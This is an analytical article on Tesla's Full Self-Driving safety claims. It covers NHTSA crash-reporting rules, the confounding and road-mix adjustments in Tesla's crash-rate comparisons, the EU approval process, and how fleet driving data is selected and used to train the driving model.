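Tesla publishes a running total of miles driven on FSD, but outsiders can't use it to calculate FSD's crash rate per mile because Tesla redacts the field that would separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes.

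### The argument over what to collect

In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on keeping the order for three more years. It received fourteen, and most were supportive but asked for changes. NHTSA decided not to make any changes for now.

NHTSA refused to add mileage mainly because the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. The order isn't designed to produce what NHTSA called "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and collecting mileage would change its focus and add to companies' work. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company, as it did in the red-light case.

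This argument is fairly strong for finding defects. Four Tesla crash reports with poor visibility in common were enough for NHTSA to open an investigation, and it didn't need a crash rate to see the pattern. Mileage matters more for judging how serious a pattern is and for checking what companies tell their customers. Senator Markey's office argued in the June letter that companies are using safety statistics to sell the technology while the regulator lacks the data to check them. The senators also wanted companies to report some events that aren't crashes, such as traffic violations and sudden stops. NHTSA had turned down a similar suggestion about near misses because of the extra work.

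The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade group for most of the industry, asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports from the order altogether. It argued that the driver is in control of a Level 2 car and that NHTSA already gets safety data from owners' complaints and from other reports that carmakers must file. It also objected to NHTSA's estimate that each report takes two hours, because companies have to review every crash they hear about to find the ones that qualify. Carmakers sent the agency about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims a year between 2018 and 2022 under another reporting program. Many of those had nothing to do with driver assistance, but the number that companies must check will grow as Level 2 spreads.

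The group is probably right that NHTSA understates the cost, but its claim that the reports are redundant is less convincing. NHTSA answered that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and the record on Tesla supports this. Owners can file complaints only if they know what went wrong and take the trouble to write in, so a driver who died in a crash can't file one.

The trade group also asked for a 5-second engagement window, in line with European rules, and a deadline of five business days. NHTSA refused both. It kept the longer window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and because a shorter one would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. It said it would keep studying the window.

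Consumer Reports wanted the order to be stricter. It argued that crash details should rarely if ever be confidential, and that a company able to receive data from its cars should have a duty to use it to find and report crashes. Such a duty would directly address the problem in the BlueCruise cases. Under the present rules, a carmaker that searches its data carefully may report more crashes than one that never looks, and so appear worse. The duty could be expensive for companies whose cars send very little data, though Consumer Reports limited it to companies with the technical ability to receive it.

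In a study of Level 4 cars, IIHS (2026) had to discard a quarter of the records it examined because the incidents happened off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't crashes. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes less severe than those people normally report to the police. Level 2 files should contain fewer minor crashes, because these don't qualify for reporting. But both sets of files can contain several records for one crash, and readers can't tell from either whether the system was still on at impact. IIHS asked NHTSA to record the level of automation in use immediately before impact, collect monthly mileage by location and stop companies from redacting whole narratives.

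NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The current order, issued in April 2025, expires after three years, and the agency can amend it without the formal public process that a regulation requires. Carmakers and their critics both want that process, for opposite reasons. When NHTSA described the plan in May 2026, it had not yet published a proposal, and it suggested that people save their larger objections until it did.

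### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ25002), a compliance check, into Tesla's crash reporting. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of being notified of them. It submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA would examine the cause and extent of the delays and Tesla's remedies.

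NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on September 25, lists 123 suspect reports. Many have consecutive or nearly consecutive numbers, which is consistent with Tesla having filed them in batches. NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash, whether it had failed to report crashes that customers had told it about, and whether faulty communication parts in the cars had delayed the data.

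Two weeks later NHTSA replaced the letter with a revised version, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). By then the agency understood that some of Tesla's data sources had not been feeding into its crash reports and that the company was working through the backlog, and it asked whether Tesla had finished. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company reportedly blamed on a drunk driver, and how Tesla handles customers' allegations that its own data don't support.

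NHTSA's definition of notice covers information a company has received in any form, including reports from vehicles. Tesla therefore probably has notice of a crash once the data reaches its servers, even if no employee finds it in the backlog until later. The definition also covers unverified allegations, so Tesla takes a risk if it dismisses a customer's claim because its own records disagree.

Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If all 123 reports were six weeks late, the total would reach that maximum, which would still be small for a company of Tesla's size.

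Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine since then, or closed the inquiry. If Tesla missed crashes before 2025 and has since fixed its data collection, its older counts may be too low, and part of the later increase could come from better reporting.

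## What Tesla's crash rates can and cannot show

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, but Tesla's cars record it, so Tesla can publish crash rates that outsiders can't calculate. In early 2026 it reported one major collision for every 5.3 million miles on FSD (Supervised) in the United States and Canada. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. It put the average for all US drivers at one every 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look eight times safer.

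Tesla first published detailed figures for FSD in November 2025, after Waymo's co-chief executive had called for more data, according to aggregoctt's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. It claimed a major collision rate one seventh of the US average. Its 2025 impact report put the rate at one eighth, according to IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026), and by November 2026 Tesla was claiming one ninth.

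### How Tesla gets to eight

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the counts behind the early 2026 figure. "Active safety features" are aids, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, that work while a human drives.

| Who or what was driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
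| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) engaged | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | Over 16,000 | About 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

The Tesla rows come from data that the cars send automatically. Tesla sensibly counts crashes regardless of fault, but it counts FSD as engaged only if it was active within five seconds before impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD six seconds before impact, the crash moves to the manual row, where it barely changes the total. Fifty such crashes would be 6% of the FSD total and 0.3% of the manual total. Tesla hasn't published how many there are.

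Tesla estimated the bottom row from two federal sources. It took miles from the Federal Highway Administration's total for all vehicles and crashes from NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System, which samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Tesla says it chose this sample because the other federal databases were less suitable. One consists mostly of minor crashes (about 72% of its crashes in 2023 caused only property damage), and the other covers only fatal ones.

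Tow-away crashes are still a much broader category than airbag crashes. A car towed for a broken wheel, with no airbag deployed, counts in the US row but not in the Tesla rows. Senator Markey's office points out that the federal data have a separate airbag category that Tesla could have used. Reuters interviewed 11 traffic-safety researchers and reported in May 2026 that Tesla's statistics were inflated about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*.

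Vehicle age also skews the comparison. The average vehicle on North American roads is about 12.6 years old and lacks much of the safety equipment that comes with any new car. A recent Tesla with FSD switched off would therefore have a lower crash rate than the average vehicle, as would a recent Toyota.

One bias makes Tesla look worse by comparison, because a Tesla reports its own airbag deployment whether or not anyone calls the police, while many other crashes go unreported. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that police never hear about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. The effect is probably modest here, because people are less likely to leave a crash unreported if it needs a tow truck.

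The Teslas without active safety features in the table are mostly early Model S cars, about as old as the average US vehicle, and they have no FSD. They still go 855,000 miles between major collisions, about 1.3 times as far as the US average. Koopman noticed the same pattern in the November 2025 figures for roads other than highways, where these old Teslas went 776,000 miles and the average vehicle 505,000. FSD can't explain that gap, so it must come from who drives Teslas, where they drive them, or how Tesla counts.

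The eightfold multiple is therefore the product of two smaller ones. Teslas driven by hand with active safety features go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. Teslas using FSD go 2.4 times as far as those hand-driven Teslas, and only this second multiple could be an effect of FSD.

Tesla's "US average" for minor collisions relies even less on national data. Tesla had no suitable federal count, so it multiplied its US figure for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. The claim about minor collisions is therefore the comparison with manual Teslas, multiplied by the same 3.3. Tesla also used data from its manually driven cars to split the US average into highway and non-highway driving.

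Tesla acknowledges that the estimate may be too high or too low, but says the comparison within its own fleet is "the most direct and statistically valid" and that the US average merely reinforces it. Tesla is right that the comparison within its fleet is better, but that raises the question of why it advertises the comparison with the US average.

### The same comparison with Teslas on both sides

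Tesla's evidence dashboard for European regulators compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on four classes of road, using North American data from January to October 2025. The rate ratio is FSD's collision rate divided by the manual rate, so 0.50 means FSD had half as many major collisions per mile.

| Road class | Major collisions on FSD | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
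|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access (residential streets) | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

These ratios mean that manual driving had 1.7 to 3.2 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD, depending on the road. Koopman had already calculated a ratio of 1.8 for highways by dividing Tesla's figure of 8.9 million miles per collision on FSD by its figure of 5 million for manually driven Teslas. Tesla had calculated a ratio of 5.9 by comparing FSD with the US average.

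Splitting the data by road type is essential because FSD miles are more likely than manual miles to be on highways, which have few intersections and no pedestrians. In the dashboard's data, 63.1% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 45.7% of manual miles.

The effect of that difference is easy to calculate with Tesla's November 2025 baselines for the average US driver, one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 elsewhere. Those are rates of 0.67 and 1.98 per million miles. Suppose two drivers are exactly that good on each kind of road and differ only in where they drive:

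- With 45.7% of miles on highways, the rate is 0.457 × 0.67 + 0.543 × 1.98 = 1.38 per million miles.
- With 63.1% of miles on highways, it is 0.631 × 0.67 + 0.369 × 1.98 = 1.15 per million miles.

The second driver has a rate about 17% lower without being any safer.

The same adjustment works on the dashboard's real data. Across the four road classes, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, and manually driven Teslas had an overall rate about 2.5 times as high. If manual drivers had spread their miles over the road classes as FSD users did, their rates would imply about 750 collisions over the same distance, just under twice the FSD count. Switching to a fairer comparison group, manually driven Teslas, and correcting for road class therefore reduces the eightfold multiple to about two, using only Tesla's data.

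In Tesla's reports, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway, where driving is harder, rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). On the same US baselines, that shift alone would raise the overall collision rate by about 7%, so a rising rate wouldn't prove that the software had become worse.

Motorhead, a blogger who is strongly critical of Tesla, thinks it has. The evidence is that airbag crashes in NHTSA's files for January to September 2026 rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 on city roads, and 160% to 536 on highways. But those files mix Autopilot with FSD, and the counts need to be compared with mileage, which was growing very quickly. FSD drove about 417 million miles on cars with the newer AI4 computer in the first quarter of 2025. A year later, all cars were driving more than 20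 million miles a day on FSD, or about 1.8 billion a quarter. The two figures cover different sets of cars, but mileage could plausibly have grown as fast as the crashes.

### What the road classes leave out

A twofold difference would still be a large benefit if FSD caused it. With 382 collisions in one group and more than 12,000 in the other, chance can't explain the gap. The remaining doubt is about confounding, meaning differences between FSD miles and manual miles that affect crashes but have nothing to do with the software. Another billion miles of data would narrow the intervals in the table but wouldn't remove any of the confounding.

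Tesla acknowledges in its dashboard, though not in its advertising, that its fleet studies do not control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that these factors could influence when drivers choose FSD. It asks regulators to read the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates.

Koopman argues that drivers probably use FSD for the easier miles. Sun glare, for example, can make the system switch off, so the human drives the dangerous minutes and FSD's crash rate reflects the rest. If, hypothetically, 20% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles happened in conditions four times as risky as normal, such as a wet night in heavy traffic, FSD would have 28% fewer collisions per mile than manual driving without being any safer. That is a fairly strong assumption, and it would still explain only part of the twofold gap. To explain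 all of it, manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same class of road.

Confounding can also make FSD look worse than it is. If people switch it on when they are tired or have been drinking, some of its miles will be unusually dangerous. Nobody outside Tesla knows which effect is larger.

People who pay for FSD may also be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners, and may live where the roads are better. The cars in the FSD column are newer too, because it covers only AI4 cars, while the manual column covers all Teslas with active safety features.

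Tesla could fix part of this, because it did so in a study of lane changes on the same dashboard. There it took the manual comparison group only from AI4 cars whose owners had turned on the FSD setting. FSD still had far fewer minor collisions, with 8 in 163 million highway lane changes against 528 in 106 million manual ones. But a lane change is only one maneuver, and when a driver takes over to force a way into a tight gap, that harder lane change counts as manual. The overall collision rates for this matched group would be more informative.

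Koopman has other objections:

- *Missing severe crashes.* Koopman knows of several fatal crashes that did so much damage that Tesla says it never received data. This matters a lot for the comparison with federal data. It should affect manual Teslas about as much as Teslas on FSD, so it may not distort the comparison between them.
- *No figures for deaths.* Tesla says its cars can't detect whether somebody died. That is true of an airbag sensor, but Tesla has to report known deaths to NHTSA and could also look in its own insurance records.
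- *The meaning of "highway".* Fatality rates on rural state highways can be several times those on interstates, so a loose definition could mix very different roads. Tesla's later dashboard largely answers this by limiting the category to divided roads with controlled access and no pedestrians or cyclists.

Koopman argues that the report supports no useful conclusion, and that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. That was reasonable for the first report, but it is harder to defend now that the dashboard breaks the data down by road class. If FSD were more dangerous, confounding would have to be strong enough to make it appear to have a twofold advantage. The later data seem to suggest that FSD with an attentive driver is probably somewhat safer than manual driving, by an unknown amount.

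Tesla also points to the trend over time. On urban collectors, FSD's major collision rate fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025 while the manual rate hardly changed, which supports the view that the software improved. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold over the same period, so the drivers were not the same people. The highway rate also rose by 17%, though an increase that small could be chance.

### Goodall's adjustment of the Autopilot figures

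Before 2025, Tesla's public safety evidence was mainly a quarterly comparison of miles per crash on Autopilot with the US average. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla said Autopilot drivers were around nine times less likely to crash than the US average, according to InsideEVs, which noted that the figure had been getting worse, as did Electrek's *Tesla’s Autopilot safety data is getting worse*. Autopilot is used mainly on highways, so the difference in road types distorted this figure even more than it distorts FSD's.

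*Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, a peer-reviewed paper by Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies Autopilot's safety, adjusts Tesla's reported crash rates for road type and driver age. Before adjustment, cars using Autopilot appeared to crash about 43% less often than cars with only active safety features. Tesla had not published where those miles were driven, so Goodall used outside data on how much of Autopilot's mileage is on freeways and how crash rates differ by road. Adjusting for road type cut the advantage to about 10%. After also adjusting for drivers' ages, the crash rate was about 11% higher with Autopilot than without it.

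The paper's final number depends on borrowed data and doesn't prove that Autopilot is harmful. The paper is still useful because it shows that two ordinary adjustments could erase a 43% advantage. Tesla's FSD dashboard makes the first adjustment directly, with much better data, and FSD keeps most of its advantage. Tesla has not made the second adjustment, for driver age, although it presumably knows the ages of many of its owners.

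Goodall also said that the newer FSD figures look fairly good on the surface, but added, "I put very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions," according to thevergetoday's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months auditing Tesla's crash counts. It checked with Tesla which collisions belonged to FSD, removed duplicates and compared the records with data from the cars. The audit makes it less likely that the counts are wrong, but RDW couldn't determine from it whether FSD had the easier miles.

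### Insurance records

Insurance claims are a source of data that Tesla doesn't control. IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), collect claims from many US insurers and compare vehicles by make, model and equipment.

In 2024 the two institutes published studies of Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems. They found no convincing evidence that automated steering and speed control prevented crashes beyond those that automatic braking and similar aids already prevented. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature. Koopman cites this conclusion in criticizing Tesla and adds that Tesla's insurance records for injury and medical claims are "lackluster".

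Those records are weaker evidence against FSD than they seem. The Nissan and BMW systems mostly keep a car in its lane and can't drive a route through a city. Insurers also record claims per insured car, so the figures cover all of a car's driving, with FSD on or off. In the dashboard's North American counts, FSD on AI4 cars accounts for only about 7% of all miles. If FSD halved collisions on those miles, the total for Teslas would fall by roughly 3.5%. Differences in repair costs, drivers and annual mileage would hide a change that small, so average insurance losses for the make can neither confirm nor refute Tesla's claim.

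A randomized trial would give much better evidence. Tesla could offer free FSD to a random group of owners and then compare all crashes in their cars, with FSD on or off, against those of owners who didn't get the offer. Because the two groups would be alike at the start, drivers' choices about when to use the system wouldn't bias the comparison. If the offer led people to use FSD for 30% of their miles and FSD halved collisions, total major collisions would fall by about 15%. Detecting that would take something like 100,000 cars in each group for a year. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States and already offers free trials.

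### Driver and software together

Even a perfect trial would measure only FSD with a driver supervising it. When the software starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, there is no collision to count. The published rate therefore depends on both the software's mistakes and how often drivers catch them.

Tesla says in its dashboard that judging FSD's safety solely on how it performs maneuvers is "a fundamental mischaracterization", because driver monitoring, warnings and the driver's ability to take over also contribute. This is correct for a Level 2 system. But according to Senator Markey's office, Tesla's chief financial officer said after the Austin Robotaxi launch that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than a human-driven one. Anyone hearing that in connection with a driverless taxi would take it as a claim about the software.

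Some of Tesla's European tests show how much the driver contributes. Between June and November 2025, trained safety drivers repeatedly drove six fixed city routes on FSD, each with many difficult junctions, trams and cyclists. Tesla scored each traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk as a pass unless the driver had to step in to keep the car safe or legal. The overall pass rate was about 99% over more than 230,000 tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. But the drivers had to step in at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights, or about one in 40. Based on the routes and the number of runs, they drove roughly 14,000 miles, so they stepped in at a traffic light about once every 17 miles.

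Tesla chose these routes for their difficulty and trained the drivers to supervise closely, so the results don't estimate how the software performs in ordinary use. The software failed every few miles, but no serious events occurred because a driver was supervising it.

A collision rate recorded with drivers supervising is weak evidence of how safe the system would be without them. On Electrek's rough estimate of 2,000 miles between critical interventions for version 14, drivers make about 2,650 critical interventions for every major collision that Tesla records. For the system to match Tesla's figure for the US average without a driver, fewer than one in 330 of those interventions could have prevented a major collision. The share may be that low, since many of the interventions would have prevented only a near miss or a dented bumper, but nobody can tell from the published rate.

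The dashboard's figures for automatic emergency braking have a related weakness. Tesla treats each activation as a near miss and reports 73% to 84% fewer of them on FSD than in manual driving. Most of that reduction is probably real, because FSD keeps its distance and brakes earlier than people do. But the emergency brakes rely on the same cameras as FSD, so if the cameras miss a hazard, both systems may fail to react and the near miss won't be counted.

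### The European approval

Tesla built the dashboard for a regulator that could refuse approval. Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation exempts new technology from rules it doesn't fit if the maker shows it is at least as safe as those rules require. One country's authority can grant the exemption provisionally, other countries can accept it for their own roads, and an EU-wide approval needs a vote by the member states. Besides the exemptions on hand reminders, distracted drivers and speed limits, Tesla asked to let the car start maneuvers by itself and corner harder than the rules allow.

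RDW granted the exemption on April 10, 2026. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that RDW's assessment drew on 1.8 million kilometers of data and more than 1,000 test runs. RDW later said that 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven 24 million kilometers on the system by mid-June "without relevant incidents".

At the time of the approval, the evidence from Europe was limited. Tesla's engineers had driven about one million miles there on FSD, with no collisions due to the system's performance. But European owners driving Teslas by hand on the same mix of roads would average only about one collision, major or minor, over that distance, so a driver no safer than they are would have none about a third of the time.

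Most of the evidence came from North America, where roads are more dangerous. On highways there, FSD had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, about the same as the 0.117 for European Tesla owners driving by hand with active safety features. FSD had a lower rate than these owners on town streets and a much lower rate on arterials. Equal safety is enough for Article 39, but matching these owners on highways is a more modest result than having 0.55 times the collision rate of American drivers.

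Data from European customers followed within months. Alvarez reports that it covers about 70,000 users between April 10 and August 24, 2026, in the first five countries to approve the system.

| Roads | Collisions on FSD | Distance on FSD | Manual collisions | Manual distance | How many times lower on FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 million km | 137 | 578.1 million km | About 5 |
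| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 million km | 490 | 717.6 million km | About 2.8 |
| All | 12 | 102.1 million km | 627 | 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 |

Tesla's headline figure is 4.1. The comparison group is reasonable because it is Teslas driven by hand in the same countries with active safety features on. According to zecar, Tesla counted manual driving only from the date each country approved FSD, so the seasons match too. But the road mix again differs, with 64% of the FSD distance on highways against 45% of the manual distance. With FSD's road mix, manual drivers would have had about 40 collisions over the same distance, which lowers the figure to about 3.4.

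The adjusted figure also rests on only twelve collisions, so chance alone leaves it anywhere between about 2 and 6.5. In July, Tesla's figure was 5.2 over 65 million kilometers, which implies around six collisions in that distance and about as many in the next 37 million. This rise in the collision rate could easily be luck. It could also be an early sign of drivers relaxing as the novelty wears off, which IIHS and MIT saw in volunteers over a single month. The data cover only the first four and a half months, so they can't show what drivers will do after two years.

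France rejected the system in its current form in July, partly because it exceeds speed limits, and Sweden and Finland have raised concerns. Tesla answers with 708 randomly chosen cases in which the car was over the limit in Europe. After leaving out slow traffic, it found that the car was at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it in 98% of them. This shows that the car speeds when other drivers do, which is what the exemption is for, but a government that wants people to slow down could accept the figures and still object.

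The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had a different complaint. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on a single national approval. RDW did examine the system at length, so the approval was hardly careless. The complaint about secrecy is weaker now that Tesla has made the dashboard public, though Tesla has not done the same for the crash narratives it files in the United States.

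EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee only discussed the file on October 6, as *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) had reported it would. Germany's transport minister supported a fast approval that week, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of countries supporting the system to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026).

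*EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting has been postponed from December 1 to December 15, and that its draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote. European customers were driving about a million kilometers a day on the system in late summer. By the meeting, they will have driven at least twice the distance over which Tesla's 12 collisions occurred, but drivers will still be choosing when to switch it on.

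## How driving data from customers' cars becomes a trained model

Tesla also uses its customers' driving to improve the software. Its supporters, and often its managers, argue that this gives the company a lead in driverless cars that others can't close. The argument has three premises:

1. Millions of cars with cameras record far more rare situations than a few thousand test cars can.
2. A driving model that trains on more of these recordings drives better.
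3. Companies with small fleets can't get comparable recordings any other way, so they can't catch up.

Only a tiny part of the driving behind Tesla's mileage figures ever reaches a training computer. Tesla's "big bet", as the researcher Weinberger called it in IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, was that a large amount of video from customers would beat a smaller amount of lidar data from a few cars driven by employees. A popular version of this argument adds a feedback loop, in which better software attracts more users and their cars supply more data. If that is right, Tesla's lead should grow over time.

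### Musk's mile targets

Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, estimated that worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving would take "something on the order of 6 billion miles". This was a guess about what regulators would want, and he didn't present it as the amount of data a model needs. He wrote that "fleet learning" was running at just over 3 million miles a day. At that pace Tesla would have reached 6 billion miles in early 2022, or sooner as it sold more cars. Musk repeated the estimate during the FSD Beta years, by then counting miles driven on FSD, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*. Customers had driven more than 6 billion miles on FSD by October 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*.

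Musk set the higher target in January 2026, just after missing his deadline for unsupervised driving. Nvidia had announced plans to work with carmakers on autonomous driving, and Tesla's supporters replied that Nvidia would be far behind on real-world training, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Responding to a post about Tesla's lead, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*). The long tail is the huge variety of situations that are each rare, but some of which a car will keep meeting.

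The six billion miles were for regulatory approval and the ten billion were for training, so Electrek is a little unfair to call this a moved goalpost.

Customers' total mileage with FSD passed ten billion miles in early May 2026, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, according to Carscoops. They were adding about 29 million miles a day, twice the rate at the start of the year. By the end of September the total was over 15 billion, according to *FSD累计行驶超150亿英里，技术壁垒到底有多高？* (底盘研究组, 2026), an AI-written article that cites Tesla's own count. Customers still had to supervise their cars. Musk has said he is "99% confident" that unsupervised driving will work everywhere on Earth in 2027, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026).

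Musk could fairly reply that he called ten billion miles necessary, not sufficient. But then reaching the target doesn't help much in predicting when driverless cars will arrive.

### Choosing what to record

Tesla's cars detect particular situations and send the company short recordings of them. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent that dates back to 2018, describes one way to do this. Andrej Karpathy led the company's computer vision work at the time.

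Suppose the software has trouble with tires lying in the road. Engineers gather a few hundred pictures of such tires and train a small classifier, a program that scores how likely a scene is to contain one. The classifier takes its input from a middle layer of the network the car already runs, so it needs little extra computing. Tesla sends it to the cars over the air, without changing the driving software. When a score passes a threshold, the car saves the recording and uploads it over Wi-Fi or a cellular connection. Staff then discard the false alarms, label the rest and retrain the main network.

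Engineers can attach conditions to these triggers, for example that a trigger works only at dawn and dusk, saves at most one recording every 30 minutes, or requires that the driver has recently switched off the automated driving. The system can collect recordings whether a human or the software is driving. Tesla could also have every car near a particular obstacle upload its video, even if a car's classifier gave the scene a low score.

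A patent covers designs that a company might use, so it doesn't prove that today's cars work this way. The design does fit what Karpathy said publicly in 2021, when Tesla wanted its cameras to judge distance and speed well enough to replace radar. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), his team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Some fired when readings from two cameras, or from a camera and the radar, didn't match. Others looked for tunnel entrances or for cars with objects on the roof.

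The team then used shadow mode, in which a new network runs in customers' cars and makes predictions without controlling anything. Tesla compared the new network's predictions with the old network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions. Engineers corrected the errors, added new recordings to the training set, retrained the network and sent it out again. They repeated this cycle seven times.

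Shadow mode can show that the network and the human driver disagree, but not what would have happened if the network had been driving. This limitation matters more for a network that chooses the car's path than it did in 2021, when Tesla was mainly testing whether the network perceived the road correctly.

A large fleet also helps only if something picks out the rare moments. Karpathy, asked whether software could invent the triggers for this, said that general triggers would miss the network's specific failures and that a person has to think of cases such as a tunnel exit. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk for the computer vision conference ICCV, described three methods Tesla now uses: explicit triggers, small networks that detect particular scenes, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. The comparison can find situations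 that nobody thought of beforehand, but it would still miss a hazard that neither the model nor the driver detected, such as a child hidden behind a parked van who never stepped out.

Drivers' interventions can also reveal problems that engineers haven't anticipated. When FSD was covering about a million miles a day, Musk said Tesla was "closing the loop on interventions very rapidly", according to Armstrong's *Tesla FSD Milestone*. But some interventions only reflect a driver's preference, so Tesla has to separate them from those that indicate a problem.

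In August 2026, Tesla said that FSD could drive more than 25,000 miles between interventions, according to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), a post by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories. This figure can hardly include every takeover, since a typical American driver would then take over only about once in two years.

### Why Tesla discards almost everything

A rough calculation shows that Tesla can keep only a little of the fleet's driving data. The 2021 training set held a million ten-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes, according to NVIDIA, whose chips Tesla used for training. That is 1.5 gigabytes per clip, or 150 megabytes for each second of driving recorded by eight cameras.

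- One hour of driving at that rate comes to 540 gigabytes.
- Tesla's fleet produces about 500 years of driving a day, as Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, told a conference in February. That is about 4.4 million hours.
- Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 billion gigabytes a day, or 2.4 exabytes.

In 2022 Tesla had 30 petabytes of video clips, according to 42how (2022). The whole fleet's recordings would fill that much storage in about 18 minutes, and even if compression shrank them a hundredfold, one day's recordings would take up most of it. Newer Teslas produce more data, because their eight 5-megapixel cameras, running at 36 frames a second, generate about 1.4 billion pixels a second before compression.

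The car's internet connection also limits how much data it can send. A half-hour commute would produce 270 gigabytes, which would take about 30 hours to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits a second.

Even strict triggers have to fire rarely. If every car saved one ten-second clip per half hour of driving, Tesla would keep about 0.6% of the footage but still collect 13 petabytes a day. Elluswamy said it would be "a tremendous waste of resources" to collect everything and filter it later, since most of it shows people driving uneventfully on the highway.

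A bigger fleet mostly gives Tesla more data to choose from. At an average of 30 mph, 4.4 million hours of driving a day is about 130 million miles. The fleet would encounter an event that happens once every 100 million miles nearly 500 times a year, while a company with a hundredth of the mileage would encounter it about five times. This is good evidence that a large fleet records more rare events. The smaller company could fill its storage with ordinary driving just as easily.

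### From labelled objects to copied driving

In 2021 Tesla trained its networks on video in which each car or pedestrian was labelled with its position, distance and speed. CleanTechnica (2021) reported Elluswamy's explanation that the networks needed more labels than Tesla's staff could produce by hand, so Tesla automated the labelling. Large networks that were too slow to run in a car processed the clips in a data center, using frames from before and after each moment. If a truck disappeared behind a bus and came out again, the software could work out where it had been. Tesla checked the labels against radar, and people corrected the errors.

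The finished set contained six billion labelled objects. Tesla could collect and label 10,000 clips in a week, a job that would have taken people several months, according to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021). Even so, Tesla had labelled only a small part of its video. Karpathy contrasted another project's labelled set of more than 100,000 examples with an "infinity-sized dataset of unlabeled clips", according to Electrek (2021).

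The end-to-end model needs fewer labels because it mainly learns by imitation. The network receives video of human driving, along with the route and the car's speed, and predicts the next steering and acceleration. The training software compares the prediction with what the driver did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Since the recording already contains the driver's action, nobody has to label it. Tesla still trains the network to predict objects, traffic lights and road edges, partly so that engineers can work out why it made a mistake.

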